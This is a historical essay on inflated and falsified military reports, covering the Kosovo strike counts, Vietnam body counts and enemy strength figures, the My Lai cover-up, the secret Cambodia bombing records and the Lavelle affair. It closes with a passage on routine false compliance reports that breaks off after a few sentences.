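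Barry's reply in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) questioned the quality of the evidence. He reported that 55 percent of the validated strikes had only one source besides the pilot. In just over four in ten of those, the source was a satellite that had detected the flash of a bomb. A flash confirms that the pilot dropped a bomb where he said he did, but usually not that he hit anything. If Barry's figures are right, more than a fifth of all validated strikes had only a flash to support the pilot's account. He added that NATO's own intelligence centre had estimated at most 341 hits on artillery, while Corley had validated 389.

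Aubin replied that where Corley's staff had accepted a single extra source, it was strong enough "to erase all doubt". He did not explain how a flash seen by satellite could be that strong. He had a better answer to Barry's allegation that the staff could build a case for only 77 tanks and then added 16 in a "final flurry". Aubin said the 77 were in addition to the 26 wrecks, and that removing ten duplicates from the total left 93. His account agrees with the breakdown published the previous September.

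The two men also disagreed about the weapons. Barry counted 956 bombs and missiles used against the tanks, only 40 of them guided. Aubin wrote that the Air Force credited guided weapons with 81.7 percent of the tank kills, which would be 76 of the 93. These figures can hardly both be right, because the 40 guided weapons would have had to destroy nearly two tanks each.

The charge of suppression is only partly convincing. Clark and Corley had announced the 26 wrecks in September 1999, eight months before Newsweek's article, so they had not hidden the most embarrassing number. But they had explained the low count by saying that the Yugoslavs had removed the other vehicles, and Corley told reporters that scars in the ground where vehicles had been towed were "clearly evident". Barry quoted the team's draft as finding "no evidence of equipment removal such as tracks". If Barry quoted the draft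 fairly, Corley left out a finding that undermined his explanation. Aubin said in defence that Corley had shown reporters video of transporters carrying away equipment under tarpaulins.

Barry also quoted Clark as telling General John Jumper, the U.S. air commander in Europe, that he could not go to NATO's political leaders and say "we made a mistake". Aubin did not dispute the quotation in his reply. The remark suggests that Clark had a reason to prefer a higher count, but in it he also called the survey "a hasty look", and he may have believed it was.

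### What the evidence supports

Nardulli and colleagues reviewed the competing counts for RAND and concluded that the true damage was uncertain, but that NATO had probably destroyed few vehicles outright. They doubted that the survey team had missed many wrecks, because it had tried to visit every site in the pilots' reports. They also doubted that the Yugoslavs had removed many, because Yugoslav forces had few heavy transporters and would have risked air attack to recover scrap. Rebecca Grant, a paid Air Force consultant who wrote *True Blue*, countered that the Yugoslavs had brought in about a hundred transporters during the withdrawal. However, allied observers saw units leave Kosovo in good order with plenty of undamaged equipment.

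If RAND's explanation is right, many of Corley's strikes could have been real. A bomb that lands nearby may break a tank's track, which the crew can repair on the spot. A survey team would then find nothing in July, but the strike would still count as successful in September. The Pentagon seems to have recognised that a successful strike did not always destroy its target. When it included Corley's chart in its January 2000 report to Congress, it cautioned that the chart gave no data on "the level of damage inflicted".

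Nardulli and colleagues also looked at the inventories that Yugoslavia had to submit each year under an arms control agreement. Between January 1999 and January 2000, its holdings fell from 1,025 tanks to 1,016, and from 787 armoured carriers and fighting vehicles to 767. It had 36 fewer artillery pieces but 21 more mortars. These figures are inconclusive, because Yugoslavia compiled them and could have replaced its losses. The fall of nine tanks is also less than the 14 wrecks the team found. But the inventories are very hard to reconcile with the destruction of 93 tanks, let alone 120.

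The Army paid for RAND's study and had an interest in showing that air power alone could not defeat an army. Lambeth's book, also from RAND, is less open to suspicion of that bias because the Air Force paid for it and Corley's own office requested it. Lambeth still judged the attacks on mobile forces in Kosovo "almost completely ineffective".

It is less clear whether the inflated totals changed any decision. Lambeth found that the hunt for hidden troops took most of the ground-attack flights and produced little, and high claims can only have made it look more worthwhile. But he thought NATO had no political choice but to pursue them, because these troops were carrying out the expulsions. Haun argued that tanks were the wrong thing to count. Yugoslav soldiers left them under cover and drove from village to village in stolen civilian cars, so even an accurate count would have shown little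 about whether NATO was protecting anyone.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025

Within hours of the United States bombing Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June 2025, and before analysts could assess the damage, President Donald Trump declared that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Fordow lies deep inside a mountain, so overhead photographs could show where the bombs entered but not what they did to the machinery below. In a preliminary assessment that reached the press two days later, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by only months. The White House rejected the assessment, and officials stressed that the agency had low confidence in it. CIA Director John Ratcliffe then said that newer intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair. In August,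 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the Defense Intelligence Agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, without publicly tying the decision to the assessment. Trump and his officials plainly wanted a favourable finding and publicly attacked an unfavourable one, but this does not establish that anyone ordered analysts to change their conclusions.

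## The body count in Vietnam

A body count is the number of enemy dead that a unit reports after an action. American units in South Vietnam reported one after nearly every fight with the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas there, or with the regular army of North Vietnam. The American plan for winning the war depended on the number of enemy dead, and so did the careers of the officers who reported it.

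### Attrition and the crossover point

Generals usually track a war by the cities their troops take and the movement of the front, but Vietnam had no such front. When a battalion cleared a valley and left, the guerrillas would come back. Washington also never allowed a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, from which the enemy sent soldiers and supplies south. The American headquarters in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), therefore relied heavily on attrition, a strategy of removing soldiers faster than the enemy can replace them.

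The crossover point was the moment when the enemy's losses would exceed its replacements. Suppose the enemy could add 8,000 people a month by recruiting in the South and sending troops from the North. If it lost 6,000 a month, its forces would still grow by 2,000, however many battles the Americans won. If it lost 10,000, its forces would shrink by 2,000 a month, and it might eventually give up. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, had to estimate both losses and replacements to know whether the enemy had reached the crossover point. Body counts were by far his most important evidence of losses.

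Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, had made his name by analysing the statistics of American air operations in the Second World War, and he wanted figures on everything. The historian Moïse doubts in *The War in Numbers* that the military would have used statistics much less without him, since its briefings stayed full of numbers long after he left. In October 1963, State Department analysts used the kind of statistics McNamara trusted to argue that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again, although by December he admitted that the analysts were right.

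Many of the available statistics measured American and South Vietnamese effort rather than results. In 1964, for example, American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols went where there were the most boats, rather than where they were most likely to catch someone carrying weapons. A count of enemy dead at least seemed to measure harm to the enemy.

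In April 1967, Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that his forces had reached the crossover point and that the enemy's strength had levelled off at 285,000, according to the CBS television documentary *The Uncounted Enemy* (1982).

### From the platoon to Saigon

Suppose a platoon of 30 soldiers fights guerrillas along a tree line at dusk. When the firing stops, the lieutenant finds four bodies. One man has a rifle beside him, but the other two men and a woman wear farm clothes and have no weapons. Blood trails lead into a wood that American artillery has been shelling, and nobody wants to search it in the dark. The lieutenant could believe that almost any number of the dead, from one to four, were guerrillas, and he could add a guess for bodies in the wood.

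He had little reason to choose the lowest. Moïse notes that officers commonly counted civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy troops. The unit that murdered villagers at My Lai in 1968 reported its victims as enemy dead. Units also competed for bodies. One young officer told interviewers for the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) that it sickened him how much his superiors cared about one more body. He said he had almost fought an adviser to the South Vietnamese army over a severed arm, because whoever got the arm got credit for the body.

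The lieutenant's number then went to his company and battalion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded in the Gulf War, led a battalion in Vietnam and recalled being radioed after battles for his body count. When he said he didn't know, he was told to make one up, and eventually he would say 250 to get rid of the callers. Inventing a number is falsification, even if a lieutenant who counts a farmer who might not have been an enemy fighter may be making an honest mistake.

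Officers also told Army War College interviewers that brigade commanders had given them a quota for the day, or had called a count inadequate and sent them back to recount. Such recounts would raise the total even if everyone counted honestly, because nobody ordered one when a count was too high.

At division level, the body count came to summarize a season's work. The opening paragraph of one quarterly report on the 25th Infantry Division credits the division and an attached brigade with 3,478 enemy "eliminated", a figure that included those killed and captured, and defectors. Morey, an Army historian, opened another by writing that the division had pre-empted "every enemy plan" and killed 1,414 soldiers.

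For every 100 enemy reported dead, MACV then added another 28 who it assumed had been wounded so badly that they would die later or never fight again. By 1967 it had raised this number to 35, so an invented count of 250 dead became a loss of nearly 340 in MACV's figures.

Commanders had little time to make their reputations by anything other than the body count. Askonas (2017) notes in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that Army officers generally held a field command for only six or twelve months. Building roads or winning support for the South Vietnamese government took much longer, but an aggressive officer could raise his body count within weeks. One officer in the Army War College's discussions suggested that battalion commanders should have a "hearts and minds" count too.

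### What the officers said

Douglas Kinnard, a brigadier general, was chief of operations analysis at MACV in 1966 and 1967. He retired in 1970, earned a doctorate and became a professor of political science. In 1974, he sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. Jones, a former Army War College teacher, reports that 64 percent, or about 111 generals, completed the survey. Of these, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent said that the kill ratio, which compared enemy dead with dead on the American side, was misleading.

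Kinnard published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reproduces some of the generals' comments. One wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" (removal from command). Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

The 61 percent who called the count "often inflated" were about 68 generals, roughly 39 percent of those Kinnard wrote to, and those who didn't reply may have had a better opinion of the count. The answer also doesn't show how large the inflation was. But these men had commanded the units that sent in the figures and had little to gain from saying they were false. Anonymity probably mattered, since Westmoreland telephoned Kinnard several times after the book came out to ask which general had made a particular comment. Kinnard wouldn't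 tell him.

The Army had heard much the same from more junior officers during the war. In April 1970 Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army War College to study officers' professional standards. The staff had ten weeks to collect questionnaires from 415 officers and send teams to six posts for discussions with about 250, most of them captains and majors.

Distorted reporting was the most common complaint in the written answers, raised by 189 of the 415 officers. That figure covers every kind of report, and the officers' most frequent example was the appraisal of officers, so it doesn't show how many objected to the body count. In the discussions, one team said, the body count provoked one of the most violent reactions it met, especially among young combat officers just back from Vietnam. "Nobody out there believes the body count," a team member reported. The captains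 were extremely worried that the president was making decisions based on these figures.

The US Army War College acknowledged that its sample was not representative, because it had chosen well-educated officers with above-average ratings, and that complaints about superiors can be excuses for one's own failings. It collected opinions and anecdotes but did not check them against unit records. However, the teams reported separately and had heard very similar stories at different posts.

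### Operation Speedy Express

In December 1968, the 9th Infantry Division began Operation Speedy Express, a six-month campaign in the northern Mekong Delta, south of Saigon. Major General Julian Ewell, whom Askonas describes as a body count enthusiast, commanded the division. By the end of May, it had reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured, but only 748 captured weapons. About 270 Americans died, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*. The division had reported about 40 enemy dead for every American killed and nearly 15 for every weapon captured.

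The kill ratio also rose, from 24 to 1 in the first month to 68 to 1 in March and 134 to 1 in April, according to a book excerpted on the reading site Bookmate. Ewell's division accounted for a third of all the enemy dead reported by the eight American divisions the Pentagon was then tracking.

A captured rifle is better evidence than a reported body because someone has to hand it in. Even an honest unit would have found fewer weapons than bodies, because guerrillas could carry off a dead comrade's rifle, porters might not have had one, and a helicopter crew firing at night could hardly land to search. But other divisions had similar difficulties, and David Hackworth, who commanded one of Ewell's battalions, said that the 9th Division captured fewer weapons per enemy killed than any other in Vietnam.

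The two main suspicions left are that the division made up many of the dead or that many of them were unarmed civilians. The number of weapons can't settle which, since neither invented deaths nor the deaths of unarmed civilians would produce captured weapons. Hackworth's testimony points to civilians. He said that "a lot of innocent Vietnamese civilians got slaughtered" because his superiors wanted the highest count in the country. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, also mentions an estimate by the Army's inspector general that there may have been 5,000 or more civilian casualties. If that is roughly right, thousands of the reported deaths may have been real but falsely recorded as enemy deaths.

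Officers told the Army War College that, after newspapers exposed My Lai, some units hid the shortage of captured weapons by keeping AK-47 rifles from one fight to place beside unarmed bodies in the next. This could make a single action look better to a visiting reporter, but it couldn't add much to a six-month total of captured weapons because the units were reusing the same rifles.

Officials working to win villagers over to the government were furious with the division because its heavy-handed methods had undone years of their work. But General Creighton Abrams, who had succeeded Westmoreland at MACV, promoted Ewell and gave him a higher command. *Troops of the 9th Infantry Division*, a page on the Mobile Riverine Force Association's veterans' site, still lists the "record number of enemy killed" in early 1969 among the division's most significant achievements.

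### How wrong the total was

Inflated field reports did not necessarily give Saigon an inflated total. Moïse argues that American or South Vietnamese troops were in a position to count fewer than half of the Communist soldiers who died. Bombs and shells killed many in places that nobody searched afterwards, disease killed others, and survivors carried away their dead. In his view, these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the falsely reported ones, and may have outnumbered them.

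Suppose 1,000 enemy soldiers die in a month and American units find 450 of the bodies. If the units report 1,000, they have invented 550 of the bodies, but their total matches the actual number of deaths.

Askonas, who draws on the work of the historian Gregory Daddis, puts the error at no more than 15 or 20 percent. He argues that small infantry patrols were the most likely to inflate their counts, but that artillery and bombing contributed more to the total, and those deaths were estimated more carefully. He also defends Westmoreland against the charge of relying blindly on the body count, saying that MACV knew the count's weaknesses and collected more than 180 measures in all.

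Another measure was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded the security and government of every hamlet in South Vietnam. Officers inflated these grades too, since their careers benefited when their districts seemed to be doing well. Moïse still thinks the grades were probably more realistic than the body count. They did drop during a Communist offensive between January and May 1968, when the share of hamlets under reasonably secure government control fell from 45 to 40 percent.

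The two historians' accounts of the total are hard to reconcile. If troops could seldom inspect the ground after a bombardment, as Moïse says, the basis for the careful estimates of bombing deaths is unclear. Askonas refers to what historians now know of North Vietnamese losses but does not show how he arrived at 15 or 20 percent, and the Communist side published few detailed statistics during or after the war. The total may well have been about right, but nobody can measure the error precisely.

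A total that is right because its errors cancel out is also of limited use. A general can't use it to judge which of his divisions is fighting well, because the division that invents the most bodies will look the best. An accurate total doesn't excuse counting civilians as enemy dead, even if a farmer killed in one province offsets a dead soldier who was never found in another.

For Askonas, the worst mistake was in the strategy, which would have been flawed even with a perfectly accurate count. The Americans badly underestimated how many deaths North Vietnam would accept. They also assumed that they could control the rate of killing, but the enemy could limit its losses by refusing to fight. Viet Cong units that had suffered heavily could wait for the Americans to leave and then carry on as before.

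This argument is strong, but even Askonas thinks the body count did serious harm in the field, where it led officers to chase enemy units instead of helping to secure and govern the villages. MACV wanted officers to do both, but it rewarded them for chasing enemy units, which produced results it could count.

### The dispute over enemy strength

A commander hoping to show that he is winning a war of attrition wants to report high enemy losses and low enemy strength. MACV's strength figures for its South Vietnamese allies were too high, partly because officers drew pay for ghost soldiers, but its figures for the enemy were too low. Some of the enemy figures had hardly any basis. MACV kept its estimate of the number of Communist political workers at exactly 39,175 from January 1966 until October 1967.

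Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, noticed that the official numbers were inconsistent. He estimated that the enemy was losing about 150,000 people a year as casualties and 100,000 as deserters, out of a force of about 280,000. "Who the hell are we fighting out there?" he asked. Either the reported losses were too high, or the enemy was replacing them very quickly, or the force was much larger than MACV thought. Adams found support for the last explanation in a captured document that listed 50,000 guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province, where MACV listed 4,500.

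By May 1967, MACV's intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to double the figure for enemy political workers and raise those for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change. McChristian told CBS that Westmoreland seemed to fear a "political bombshell" in Washington. In his own interview, Westmoreland admitted that politics had played a part but said he blocked the change mainly because he didn't believe the figures. He argued that many of the extra people were teenagers and old men with no real military value.

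That was a reasonable dispute about whom to count, but what MACV did next is harder to defend. At meetings with the CIA that summer, its analysts presented figures that they themselves thought were too low. Even with those figures, the total was heading well above 400,000, while the press had been given 297,000. Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, McChristian's successor, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total higher than the one given to the press.

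In October, MACV solved the problem by leaving the militia and political workers out. The published total fell from 295,840 to 235,852, even though the estimates for guerrillas and support troops had gone up. The omission also made the crossover calculation less meaningful, because a platoon could still report a dead militiaman as an enemy loss although militiamen were no longer counted in the total that losses were supposed to reduce.

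CBS accused military intelligence of conspiring to suppress and alter the figures. Westmoreland sued the network for $120 million in 1982 and withdrew the suit in 1985, before the jury could decide it.

The pressure for lower numbers also affected counts of North Vietnam's regular troops, whose status as soldiers was not in dispute. On 31 January 1968, as the Communists launched the Tet Offensive against cities across South Vietnam, MACV listed 55,744 of these troops in the country. By July, it admitted that there had been 93,501. Moïse believes that if MACV had acknowledged the build-up in January, people might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously. Within a month of the attack, intelligence officers had raised the January figure to 77,800, but they don't seem to have sent that report even to the White House.

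## Concealment of My Lai and of forbidden bombing

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred villagers in and around My Lai, a hamlet in South Vietnam, and their division reported a victory over the Viet Cong. The division's officers kept the killings from higher headquarters for a year. Subordinates also falsified the official records of American bombing in Cambodia and North Vietnam, but in those cases their senior commanders received accurate accounts.

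### Ninety enemy dead by 08:40

Most of the evidence about the My Lai reports comes from the Peers Inquiry, which Lieutenant General William Peers led for the Army in 1969 and 1970. C Company, under Captain Ernest Medina, did the killing at My Lai. Medina reported to Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who led a battalion-sized task force. Barker reported to Colonel Oran Henderson, who had just taken over the 11th Brigade, and Henderson reported to Major General Samuel Koster, who commanded the Americal Division. Above Koster were a Marine headquarters and MACV, which Westmoreland still commanded.

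According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, Barker wrongly expected a Viet Cong battalion to be in the area and most civilians to have left for market by seven. C Company landed at 07:30, met no resistance, and killed mainly old men, women and children. The Inquiry counted at least 175 to 200 dead at My Lai from American testimony alone, and thought the number for the whole village of Son My, which included My Lai, might exceed 400. The Nation (2018) gives 504.

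At first, C Company seems to have reported everyone it killed in the hamlet as Viet Cong. It had reported 15 dead by 07:58. At about 08:30, Barker, who was circling in a helicopter, heard by radio that the count had reached 84, and ten minutes later his headquarters recorded the 69 new deaths at a spot inside My Lai. The total for the company's area then stood at 90 and never rose again, although one platoon went on killing until perhaps 10:30. The Inquiry's chapter on suppression, reproduced by the website Famous Trials, suggests that Barker's headquarters had probably stopped recording the deaths. It may have stopped because Henderson had ordered an end to the "unnecessary killing", or because a higher number would have attracted attention.

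The report of the 69 deaths also changed on its way up. Barker's headquarters passed on its other body counts that day immediately but held this one for nearly an hour. When the brigade recorded it at 09:30, the report attributed the deaths to artillery and placed them 600 metres outside the hamlet. Without these changes, the division would have read that one company had shot 83 people in a single hamlet and suffered no casualties. The Inquiry inferred that someone had altered the report to avoid questions about this. It accused Henderson of taking part in the false report or condoning it. It could not establish who had made the changes, because Barker had since died and several staff officers refused to testify further.

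B Company reported another 38 Viet Cong dead in a nearby hamlet, where it may have killed as many as 90 civilians. The Inquiry had evidence that a lieutenant there knew most or all of the 38 were women and children. His captain told Barker that no women or children had died, and may have believed it. If so, the captain passed on in good faith a report that the lieutenant had falsified.

Together, the reports totaled 128 enemy killed and three weapons captured. *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up* (Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz, 1976) reprinted the Inquiry's list of signs that should have made commanders suspicious. Barker's task force usually captured about one weapon for every ten enemy it reported killed, but this time the ratio was one to 43. C Company's only casualty was a man who had shot himself. Nobody had called for artillery or air support after the landing, which was very unusual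 in a real fight. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Luper, whose guns had supposedly killed the 69, told the Inquiry that 100 shells could kill that many troops caught in the open, but nobody had reported any troops in the open. The commanders were under pressure to produce enemy dead, and none of them asked which unit the dead belonged to. MACV, which had only the statistics, congratulated the division.

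A villager had told C Company that 30 to 40 Viet Cong left My Lai before the soldiers landed. The brigade recorded this correctly, but the division logged "lots of VC" in the area. The Inquiry thought this could have been a mistake or a lie. The brigade's news sheet, drawing on an Army journalist who had watched some of the killings, reported 35 Viet Cong moving into the village. The division then asked for a special report on the operation because it had apparently gone so well. In his report, dated 28 March, Barker described a fight with two Viet Cong companies and several guerrilla platoons that lasted until 16:30. The Inquiry called this "pure fabrication".

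### Thompson's complaint

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson flew a scout helicopter over My Lai that morning. He marked wounded villagers with smoke so the soldiers would treat them, then watched soldiers shoot the first one he had marked. He landed several times to help. Once, while rescuing women and children from a bunker, he told his gunners to fire on the American soldiers if they came closer.

Shortly before noon, Thompson reported what he had seen to his company commander, Major Frederic Watke. Other airmen backed him up, and those present heard the word "murder" and estimates of more than 100 dead. Watke took the complaint to Barker, who commanded the accused troops. Barker left, supposedly to visit C Company, and later said he had found nothing to support the complaint. Watke thought Barker was lying but waited until ten that night to tell his own battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel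 John Holladay.

The next morning, Watke and Holladay reported the complaint to Brigadier General George Young, an assistant division commander, and Young told Koster at about noon. Young testified that he had heard only about a confrontation between airmen and infantry after some civilians were caught in crossfire. Watke and Holladay both said they had told him of "lots of unnecessary killing". The Inquiry concluded that they had given the generals a muted version that still included the indiscriminate killing of civilians. Neither man had taken written statements from the crews or sent a helicopter to check, although anyone who flew over My Lai below 1,000 feet on the morning of the 16th could have seen the bodies.

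Koster had other reasons to be suspicious. Henderson had told him on the morning of the 16th that he had seen six to eight dead civilians, and by evening the reported number was 20. That afternoon, Henderson had also ordered C Company back to My Lai to count the dead civilians and find out how they had been killed. Medina objected over the radio that it was late and that there might be mines. Koster, who was listening, asked about the order. Medina told him that 20 to 28 civilians had died, and Koster cancelled it. The late hour and the risk of mines were plausible reasons, but he could have sent C Company or another company the next day. MACV's rules required him to report the civilian deaths, and he did not.

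### Henderson's twenty civilians

Instead, Koster had Young tell Henderson, the commander of the accused brigade, to investigate. On 18 March, Henderson heard detailed accounts from Thompson and probably two other airmen. He then questioned Medina, whose explanation of the civilian deaths left him "suspicious", and spoke to 30 or 40 men from C Company as they got off their helicopters. He congratulated them on the operation, asked the whole group whether anyone had seen an atrocity, and took their answer as a no. After a short flight over the area, he stopped investigating.

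Henderson told Koster that artillery and helicopters had killed 20 civilians by accident, and that Thompson was the only person he could find who had seen anything unusual. In April, a Vietnamese district chief wrote that American troops had allegedly killed more than 400 people in one hamlet of Son My and 90 in another. Koster did not order a new investigation, but he told Henderson to put his findings in writing. Henderson's two-page report repeated the figure of 20, dismissed the larger number as Viet Cong propaganda and did not mention Thompson. Koster later testified that he had found this report unacceptable and that Barker had then carried out a formal investigation. Henderson also described Barker's report in detail, but the Inquiry concluded that it had never existed.

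The Inquiry found that people at every level of command in the division had, "both wittingly and unwittingly", suppressed information about the killings. It believed Henderson had deliberately deceived his superiors. It thought Koster and Young had probably believed, at least until April, that they were concealing 20 to 28 accidental deaths. That was still suppression, but of something far less serious than what had happened. When the district chief's figures arrived, the generals seem to have been unable or unwilling to believe anything that contradicted the first account.

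Someone had also removed nearly all the relevant documents from the division's files. A copy of Henderson's report survived among the brigade's intelligence papers, where nobody would normally have put it.

### Ridenhour's letter

Ronald Ridenhour had served in the same brigade but was not at My Lai. He heard about the killings in April 1968 from a friend who had been there with C Company, and over the next seven months he sought out or ran into four more witnesses. One of them, Michael Bernhardt, said Medina had told him not to do anything stupid like writing to his congressman.

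Ridenhour wrote to Congress on 29 March 1969, after leaving the Army. He explained in *Ridenhour's Letter* (1969) that he had considered sending his account to newspapers but thought a congressional investigation was more likely to do some good. He sent copies to 23 members of Congress, President Richard Nixon, the secretaries of State, Defense and the Army, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This bypassed every officer who had a reason to stop the story. Army rules required soldiers to report war crimes to their commanding officer, but did not make clear what to do if that officer had taken part.

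According to TIME's *My Lai*, the Pentagon treated the letter about the massacre as a crank letter until Representatives Mendel Rivers and Morris Udall asked about it. Colonel William Wilson, who investigated the allegations for the Army's inspector general and described the investigation in American Heritage's *I Had Prayed to God That This Thing Was Fiction…* (2024), thought the Army had acted promptly. The dates fit TIME's account at least as well, since Rivers's committee demanded an investigation on 7 April and Westmoreland's office did not acknowledge the letter until 12 April.

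Wilson interviewed Ridenhour on 29 April and travelled the country questioning men from C Company, most of whom had left the Army and did not have to talk to him. On 13 June, Thompson picked Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader, out of a line-up. On 16 July, a former private named Paul Meadlo confessed that he and Calley had shot a group of about 80 villagers. It had taken Wilson less than three months to establish what Henderson had denied for a year. The Inquiry later concluded that any serious attempt to question the witnesses in 1968 would have revealed the whole story.

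On 5 September 1969, the Army charged Calley with 109 deaths, according to ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*. In March 1970 it charged 14 officers over the cover-up, but it dropped most of the cases before trial. A court-martial acquitted Medina of all charges, and another later acquitted Henderson in December 1971. The Army demoted Koster to brigadier general, censured him and Young, and took back a medal from each. Calley received a life sentence, which his superiors cut to ten years, and he served less than three under house arrest. Goldstein and colleagues noted that, of the 30 people the Inquiry named, a military court had held only Calley to account.

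### Whether the Inquiry spared Westmoreland

Westmoreland was the Army's chief of staff by 1969, and he and the secretary of the Army jointly ordered the Inquiry. Peers was therefore investigating events in his superior's old command. In The Nation, the journalist Gareth Porter accused Peers of shielding Westmoreland from responsibility for the massacre.

Porter's main evidence is a MACV directive about areas where American forces could fire freely. The Inquiry reported that these zones were supposed "to exclude populated areas". Porter obtained the directive and found that the sentence continued "except those in accepted VC bases". The Viet Cong had controlled the area around My Lai for years, so the omitted exception could have applied to it. At least one American officer understood the policy that way. Lieutenant Colonel William Guinn, an adviser in the province, told the Inquiry that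 even if a report of 427 deaths there was true, he didn't consider the deaths a war crime because the victims were in a free-fire zone.

This is good evidence that the Inquiry made MACV's policy look more protective than it was. But the Inquiry's report also says that, under the same directive, living in a Viet Cong-controlled area did not by itself make someone Viet Cong. Permission to shell a hamlet is also different from permission to round up and shoot its inhabitants. Porter does not show that Westmoreland ordered the massacre, or that he knew in 1968 that the division's reports were false.

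The evidence about Peers's motive is weaker. It rests on a 2008 interview with Jerome Walsh, one of the Inquiry's lawyers, who said that Peers had hoped to command the Eighth Army in South Korea and needed Westmoreland's support. Peers had died 24 years earlier and could not reply. He may have gone easy on Westmoreland to win that support, but his report risked losing him the Army's favour by accusing two generals and much of a division's command of serious failures.

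### Two sets of records for Cambodia

In March 1969, American B-52s began secretly bombing North Vietnamese bases in neutral Cambodia. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia*, officers briefed the crews on a target in South Vietnam, and the bombers took off for it, but during the flight they received orders to bomb a target in Cambodia instead.

Major Hal Knight, who supervised radar crews in South Vietnam, described his part in the concealment to the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1973. American Heritage reports that a courier from Abrams's headquarters brought him the real coordinates by hand. After the raid, Knight burned the evidence of the real target, and false data entered into the Pentagon's computers showed that the aircraft had bombed South Vietnam. A small group of officials received accurate information through separate messages. Anyone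 else who looked at the records, even with clearance to see secret documents, would have found an ordinary mission.

TIME's *More Revelations on Bombing* put the total at 3,630 unreported missions and more than 100,000 tons of bombs over 14 months. The secret B-52 operation ended in May 1970, but a former Air Force captain testified that he had been told to falsify reports of later fighter-bomber strikes in Cambodia as well.

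Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, denied ordering any falsification. The Senate committee then released a November 1969 memorandum from General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, with Laird's initials on it. Wheeler had proposed sending 41 B-52s to Cambodia while others bombed targets in South Vietnam and Laos, partly to provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries". Laird still maintained that he had approved only a special reporting procedure, but that procedure put false targets in official records, which is falsification. Officers made the false entries on orders from above, deceiving Congress and much of their own service.

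### General Lavelle's strikes

After the United States halted its bombing of North Vietnam in 1968, it kept sending unarmed reconnaissance aircraft there with fighter escorts. The fighters could attack air defences that fired on American aircraft or were "activated against" them. A receiver in the cockpit warned pilots when a missile or gun radar had locked on.

General John Lavelle, who took over the Seventh Air Force in July 1971, came to believe this warning was too late to be useful. The North Vietnamese had linked their radars, so a missile crew could track an aircraft using data from other radars and switch on its own just before firing. Lavelle concluded that the defences were now "activated against" every American aircraft over the North.

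On 23 January 1972, Lavelle's aircraft bombed the airfield at Dong Hoi, and a crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle said that they could not report "no reaction". *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026) traces how this remark led to a false report. Lavelle said he had meant that the crew should report hostile radar, but his director of operations, Major General Alton Slay, told the wing commander to report that the enemy had fired. The standard form had entries for missiles, antiaircraft guns, small arms and fighters, but not for radar, and the wing's intelligence analysts chose antiaircraft guns. The wing commander recalled Slay telling him that on every mission, "regardless of whether or not there is a reaction you will report reaction". The wing also sent Slay an accurate account of each strike, which he passed to Lavelle.

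Lonnie Franks, an intelligence sergeant at the wing's base in Thailand, wrote to his senator about the false reports. The Air Force's inspector general found 28 unauthorised missions, involving 147 flights by individual aircraft. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, removed Lavelle, who retired as a major general, two ranks lower.

Clodfelter argues that Lavelle neither broke the rules nor falsified reports. His best evidence on the bombing is Nixon's secret tapes. On 3 February 1972, Nixon told the American ambassador to South Vietnam that Abrams could attack missile sites, and added, "Do it, but don't say it." Nixon received accurate summaries of about 70 percent of the disputed strikes and did not complain. That June, he privately called the case against Lavelle "a bad rap" but told the press that the dismissal was appropriate.

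However, Nixon gave that instruction after three of the disputed strikes had taken place. Laird had already encouraged Lavelle to make the most of his existing authority. But after Lavelle bombed a radar station on 5 January, the Joint Chiefs told Abrams that this broke the rules and must not happen again.

In 2010, the Senate Armed Services Committee refused a Pentagon request to restore Lavelle's rank posthumously. Congress later raised him to lieutenant general in its defence legislation for 2025, following the findings of a committee under William Webster, a former FBI director. The committee had found that Lavelle served honourably until he became a four-star general, but declined to say the same of his time in Vietnam. Clodfelter objects that it reported in May 2015, months before the government declassified important documents.

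Those documents support Lavelle more on the bombing than on the reports. He said he did not know the standard form existed until the inspector general showed him one, and the Pentagon's general counsel doubted that anyone could prove intent to deceive when officers had told their superiors the truth. But the analysts recorded antiaircraft fire at Dong Hoi when there had been none, and that entry was still false despite an accurate account in another file. Whether Lavelle ordered the falsification depends largely on what he meant by "no reaction".

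## Routine false compliance and readiness reports in the US armed forces

The false reports about My Lai and Cambodia hid events that officers badly wanted to keep secret, but American officers also sign false reports about seemingly minor matters, such as whether a squad took an online course or a captain held a quarterly talk with his lieutenant. Many of these reports count as falsification because the signer knows the course or talk never took place.

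### Fitting 297 days of training into 256

The Army's chief of staff asked a group of officers in the Army War College's class of 2001 to list all the training that higher headquarters required of company commanders. He hoped to halve the training not directly linked to combat. The officers found more than 100 requirements, from marksmanship to an hour a year on the benefits of an honourable discharge.

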